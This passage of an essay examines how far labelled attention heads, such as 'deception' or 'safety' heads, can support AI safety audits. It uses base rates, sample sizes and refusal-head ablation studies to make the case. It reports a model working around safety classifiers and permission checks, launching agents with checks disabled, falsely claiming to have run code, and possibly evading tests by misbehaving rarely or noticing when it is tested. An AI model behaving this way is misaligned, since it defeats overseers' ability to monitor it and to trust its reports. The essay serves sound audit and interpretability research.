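| The head is silent, so the model is not deceiving | The model has no other route to deception |
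| Changing the head will stop the deception safely | Both |

Even the third claim may not support the first conclusion if "role" means an operation. Suppose the head's one operation is to fetch a fact that the next sentence will contradict. The head would be active when the model lies, but also when it writes fiction or corrects a user's mistake. So a head with a single operation may not be specific to deception, as the auditor needs it to be.

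### What an active head shows

Suppose the head is active in 90% of deceptive conversations and in 10% of others, and the model deceives in 1% of conversations. In 10,000 conversations, we would expect:

| | Head active | Head silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is deceiving when the head is active is

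$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{1{,}080} \approx 8.3\%.$$

A researcher might test a head on equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations and find that 90% of those that activate it are deceptive. The researcher should not expect the same after release, when deception is much rarer. If 1% of conversations were deceptive, eleven out of twelve that activated the head would be honest, even though the head responded to each kind of conversation as it did in the test.

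What matters most is how often the head is active in honest conversations. If that rate fell from 10% to 1%, the probability would rise to 48%, and at 0.1% it would reach 90%. For a behaviour this rare, "near-exclusive" therefore means that the head is active in about one honest conversation in a thousand.

A second job can easily push a head above that rate. If an auditor knew the line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 only for joining the two parts of a year, every line break could set off a false alarm. The auditor can reduce false alarms by checking what an active head writes, because a head can write the results of different jobs in different directions. Suppose a second job activates the head in 8% of honest conversations and the auditor can recognise that job's output. The false-alarm rate then falls from 10% to 2%, and the probability of deception after an alarm rises from 8.3% to 31%.

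Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use brain scans to work out what a person is thinking. An experimenter gives people a task and finds which regions become active, which shows how likely the activity is given the mental process. To infer the process from the activity, the experimenter needs to know how likely the process is given the activity. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack called this kind of inference "reverse inference". He used a database of published experiments to test it on Broca's area, a region known for its part in language. If a task was as likely as not to involve language, seeing activity in Broca's area raised that probability only to 69%, because many other tasks activate the region too.

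Most studies of attention heads also start from a task and look for the heads that matter for it, so they rarely measure how often those heads are active outside that task. But interpretability researchers can measure this more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can run a model on as many inputs as they like.

### What silence and interventions show

In the example, the probability of deception falls from 1% to 0.11% when the head is silent. That is useful evidence, but the head is also silent in one in ten deceptive conversations. In a million conversations, an auditor relying on it would miss 1,000 of the 10,000 deceptive ones.

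The 0.11% also depends on the model continuing to deceive in the same way. Suppose the developer trains the model until the head is no longer active during deception. If this eliminates the 90 cases in which the head was active but leaves the other ten, the model will still deceive in ten conversations out of 10,000. The head will be inactive in all ten, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the model had stopped deceiving.

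Ablating the head can reveal other routes to deception, but only on the prompts tested, and self-repair can make the result hard to interpret. If the model stops deceiving without the head, it had no effective backup on those prompts, though it might still have one on others.

Intervening on a head can also do harm that a safety test does not measure. For example, removing head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small to stop the model copying digits would also make it worse at completing web links. A general benchmark might contain too few links to show the damage. Before changing a head, an auditor should look for its other behaviours in ordinary text and test those directly.

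### How many inputs are enough

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ on each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance requires about $3/p$ prompts, or about 300,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. Conversely, if a behaviour never appears in $n$ random prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$.

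The number of prompts tested limits any claim that a head has only one role. The study of head 1.4 in the four-layer model used 5,000 prompts, a large sample for one head, but a role that appears in fewer than one prompt in 1,700 could still be missing from it.

The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises the behaviour when it appears. If a reviewer notices only half of the cases, the required sample doubles to 600,000. Reviewers can miss even common cases. For example, nobody noticed that the line width head failed on the years from 1987 to 1999 until Luger and colleagues tested individual years.

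An audit's result applies only to the kind of input sampled. A clean result on 300,000 web pages would be weak evidence about a model working as an agent, writing code and using tools. Researchers first studied the answer selection head on multiple-choice questions, but the ordinary texts that activated it most strongly included no such questions.

Two methods partly avoid these limits. Researchers can write inputs designed to trigger a suspected role, so that rare cases appear often in the test. They can also test the head's matrices directly, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7. This covers every token, including rare ones, but not every context.

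A model could in principle evade a test by misbehaving too rarely to be caught in the sample. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of this ability. Anthropic asked the model to do something harmless, such as use a particular variable name, in 1% of its responses, and collected 4,000 responses in each of several settings.

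When the prompt supplied a random string or a working procedure for generating one, Mythos 5.1 performed the action less than 1% of the time. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never performed the action in 4,000 responses. By the rule above, this suggests a true rate below about one in 1,300. Anthropic concludes that the model is no better at this than earlier ones, but notes that a test of fixed size is less likely to catch a model that acts more rarely than it intends to.

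### Heads labelled as safety heads

The labels most relevant to an audit are those for heads that help a model refuse harmful requests. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that disabling one head in a chat version of Llama 2 made the model answer many more harmful requests. The effect was smaller in Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama 2.

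Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found a similar concentration in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing a small share of their heads made the models refuse far less often. In Llama 2, some heads were important for all 50 harmful requests tested.

These experiments are good evidence that the heads take part in refusal. But with a sample of only 50, the heads could still be unimportant for up to about 6% of similar requests, and the sample provides even less evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

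The evidence that refusal is the heads' main role is much weaker. Huang and colleagues tested how the model handled harmful requests without the heads, so their results cannot show what the heads do for harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues report that the heads they found have little effect on helpfulness. This counts against a large second role, but a broad test of helpfulness could miss a narrow role such as copying digits.

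They also found that models trained from the same base model shared some of their safety heads, which suggests that these heads may have a more general function. Developers usually teach a model to refuse after training the base model, so the shared heads may already have been doing something that refusal could use, such as recognising dangerous subjects. A head that recognises poisons would help a model refuse to explain a murder, but it could also help the model answer a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. In that case, "safety head" would correctly describe one of the head's roles but would be a poor description of the operation it performs.

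The two groups also disagree about where the heads are. Huang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and later layers, and report that those found by Zhou and colleagues are mainly in early layers. Both groups studied Llama 2, so a difference between models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. They used different criteria and may have found different stages of the same process, with early heads detecting the request and later ones helping to produce the refusal. An auditor who reads that a model has "safety heads" needs to know which criterion the researchers used.

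As more heads were removed, one of the four models, an early version of Qwen, increasingly replied that it was not sure what the user meant. In the most extreme condition, it gave this kind of reply nearly half the time. Beyond a certain point, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. Huang and colleagues caution that the vague replies do not mean the model had become safe again. Auditors who counted only harmful answers could mistake a damaged model for a safer one.

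Huang and colleagues then tried to spread the role across more heads. They trained the models further on harmful requests and refusals while randomly switching off half of the heads in each layer, so that the role could not depend entirely on a few heads. To preserve the models' other abilities, they also trained the models, with all heads switched on, to keep giving their original answers to ordinary requests.

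Afterwards, removing heads reduced the models' refusals much more gradually. The models also resisted most of the manipulative prompts in the study, although one remained partly vulnerable. On seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, most scores changed by less than two points, and the largest fall was about 2.5 points. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose or fell by no more than 2.5 points. The researchers could not tell whether the small losses came from the method or from the limited data they used to preserve other abilities.

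So training can spread refusal across more heads, at least in models of this size. This makes a model more robust, but it also makes labels for its heads less useful, because an auditor learns less from seeing that any one head is inactive. Developers should still prefer the robust model, even if it is harder to audit head by head.

### What published audits rely on

Labelled heads play little part in the system cards that Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026. The alignment evidence in the Mythos 5.1 card is mainly behavioural. In an automated audit, other AI models ran about 4,100 investigations of the model, most with many conversations. Anthropic also monitored the model's behaviour when staff used it, reviewed transcripts from training, and tested the model's honesty and its ability to carry out harmful side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls the automated audit "the most comprehensive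 alignment test we run" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch page for a later model.

By monitoring real use, Anthropic found rare behaviour that a test of this size could miss. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled. A behaviour that occurs in exactly 0.01% of outputs would have only a one-in-three chance of appearing in 4,100 random samples. The comparison is rough because the investigations are designed to provoke bad behaviour, which should make it more common than in ordinary use.

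Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.1's internals, because a sufficiently clever model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activations at one token into a description in words. A Claude model used this tool to look for places where the descriptions differed from or went beyond what Mythos 5.1 had written, and people reviewed the results. The section on this work does not mention attention heads.

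In one example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game. The model reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

Earlier cards used other methods, also mostly to study what the model represents. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic compared internal representations from different stages of training and suppressed those related to awareness of being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. Attribution graphs trace how features affect one another. Heads can appear in them as links, but the graphs do not depend on each head having one label.

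Features suit safety audits better than head labels do because auditors mostly want to know what a model represents, such as whether it represents its input as a test. A label like "induction head" describes an operation that a model can use in both honest and dishonest text. Heads are more useful for tracing where a piece of information came from.

All these cards come from one company, and other developers may work differently. Outside evaluators often cannot examine heads. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 through an API, which let it send tasks to the model and read the replies.

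Reverse inference is still a problem for audits that do not use head labels. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes of the model that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware" that some of its destructive actions are transgressive. To judge such a conclusion, a reader would need to know how often the same internal signs appear when the model is doing nothing wrong. In the browser game example, the useful comparison would be with sessions in which the model did run the simulation. If some of those runs were also described as fabricated, the descriptions would be much weaker evidence. The September card's section on the model's internals does not give a rate for such comparisons.

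But Anthropic used the tool mostly on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, which makes the inference stronger. If half of the flagged transcripts were deceptive, instead of 1%, and a sign appeared in 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the others, then 90% of the transcripts with that sign would be deceptive. A labelled head with the same rates would also be much more useful for following up suspicious cases than for monitoring every conversation.

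Auditors may come to depend more on internal evidence. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its visible reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### A model claim

Outside evaluators already publish claims with explicit limits. METR names the two questions it tried to answer about Claude Opus 5.5: whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. It adds that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. A claim about a head can be equally specific. For head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, it might read:

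| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The head's main role is copy suppression: it lowers the probability of an earlier token that the model is about to repeat |
| Inputs tested | Web pages from OpenWebText, plus artificial prompts |
| Share of effect explained | 76.9% of the direct effect on predictions; many other late heads score above 50% on the same test |
| Part of the head tested | QK and OV circuits, separately and together |
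| Other roles found | None confirmed, but a stricter test left much of the head's attention unexplained |
| Backups checked | Head 11.10 also suppresses names, so the silence of 10.7 does not show that nothing is suppressing them |
| Withdraw the claim if | The share falls to about 50% on a new kind of text, or an unrelated role turns out to explain more of the effect |

The last row is the easiest to leave out, but without it, whoever makes the claim can explain away any later result. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each new system card, makes a similar complaint about tests for biological risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreeing with Anthropic that the model did not reach the higher threshold but asking what score would have counted as reaching it.

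The same form can correct a claim that goes too far. An auditor who had read the research on refusal might write: "We have identified the model's safety heads, and they are working, so the model will refuse harmful requests." For the four models that Huang and colleagues studied, the evidence supports something closer to this:

Four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters refused much less often on 50 harmful requests from one benchmark when a small share of their heads was removed, so those heads take part in refusal. The experiments removed whole heads, so they do not show whether the QK or the OV circuits matter more. Refusal may not be the heads' main role, because the experiments did not look for other roles in harmless text. One model also gave more confused answers without these heads. Nobody has measured how far other heads compensate for the loss of each one. The claim that these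 heads take part in refusal does not apply to a model that still refuses without them, or to one that has had more safety training since the test.

This version gives an auditor a reason to recheck these heads after the developer changes the model. The auditor cannot infer that a request is harmful from the heads being active, or that the model is safe from the heads working.

### Whether this standard costs too much

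One objection is that auditors don't have time to do this. Even Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and time for an audit is limited. METR, for example, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days.

But an auditor needs such a claim only for a head that supports one of the audit's conclusions, and most audits would have few or no heads like that. An auditor can also write "not tested" in any row, which takes no extra work and lets readers know which conclusions to avoid.

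Much of the remaining work is automatic, since a computer can record a head's activity on 300,000 prompts without anyone reading them. Deciding what the head was doing takes more effort, but an auditor can use a small random sample. If the auditor reads 300 randomly chosen cases in which the head was active and all of them fit the label, then with 95% confidence the label fails in no more than about 1% of active cases. Reading 300 short passages might take a day or two. If the prompts resemble the model's real use, the sample also estimates the probability the auditor wants, which is how often the behaviour is present when the head is active, without a separate calculation from Bayes' rule.

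The sample has to be random, because the 300 strongest examples would reveal little about a role in which the head is weakly active.

The objection is right about the strongest claims. Showing that a head has no other role anywhere, or that a model has no other route to a behaviour, could take more work than any audit can do. In that case, auditors can combine the head with other evidence. In the deception example, the head's activity raises the odds of deception ninefold, from 1:99 to 1:11, which is a probability of 8.3%. A second sign with the same error rates would raise the probability to 45%, and a third would raise it to 88%. These figures hold only if the signs' errors are independent. Two heads that read the same feature would tend to raise false alarms together, so a better second sign would be evidence from outside the model, such as a log showing that the model never ran the test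 it described.

Developers already make much longer arguments in a similar form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. If a labelled head were ever used as evidence for such a claim, stating its limits would add about a page.
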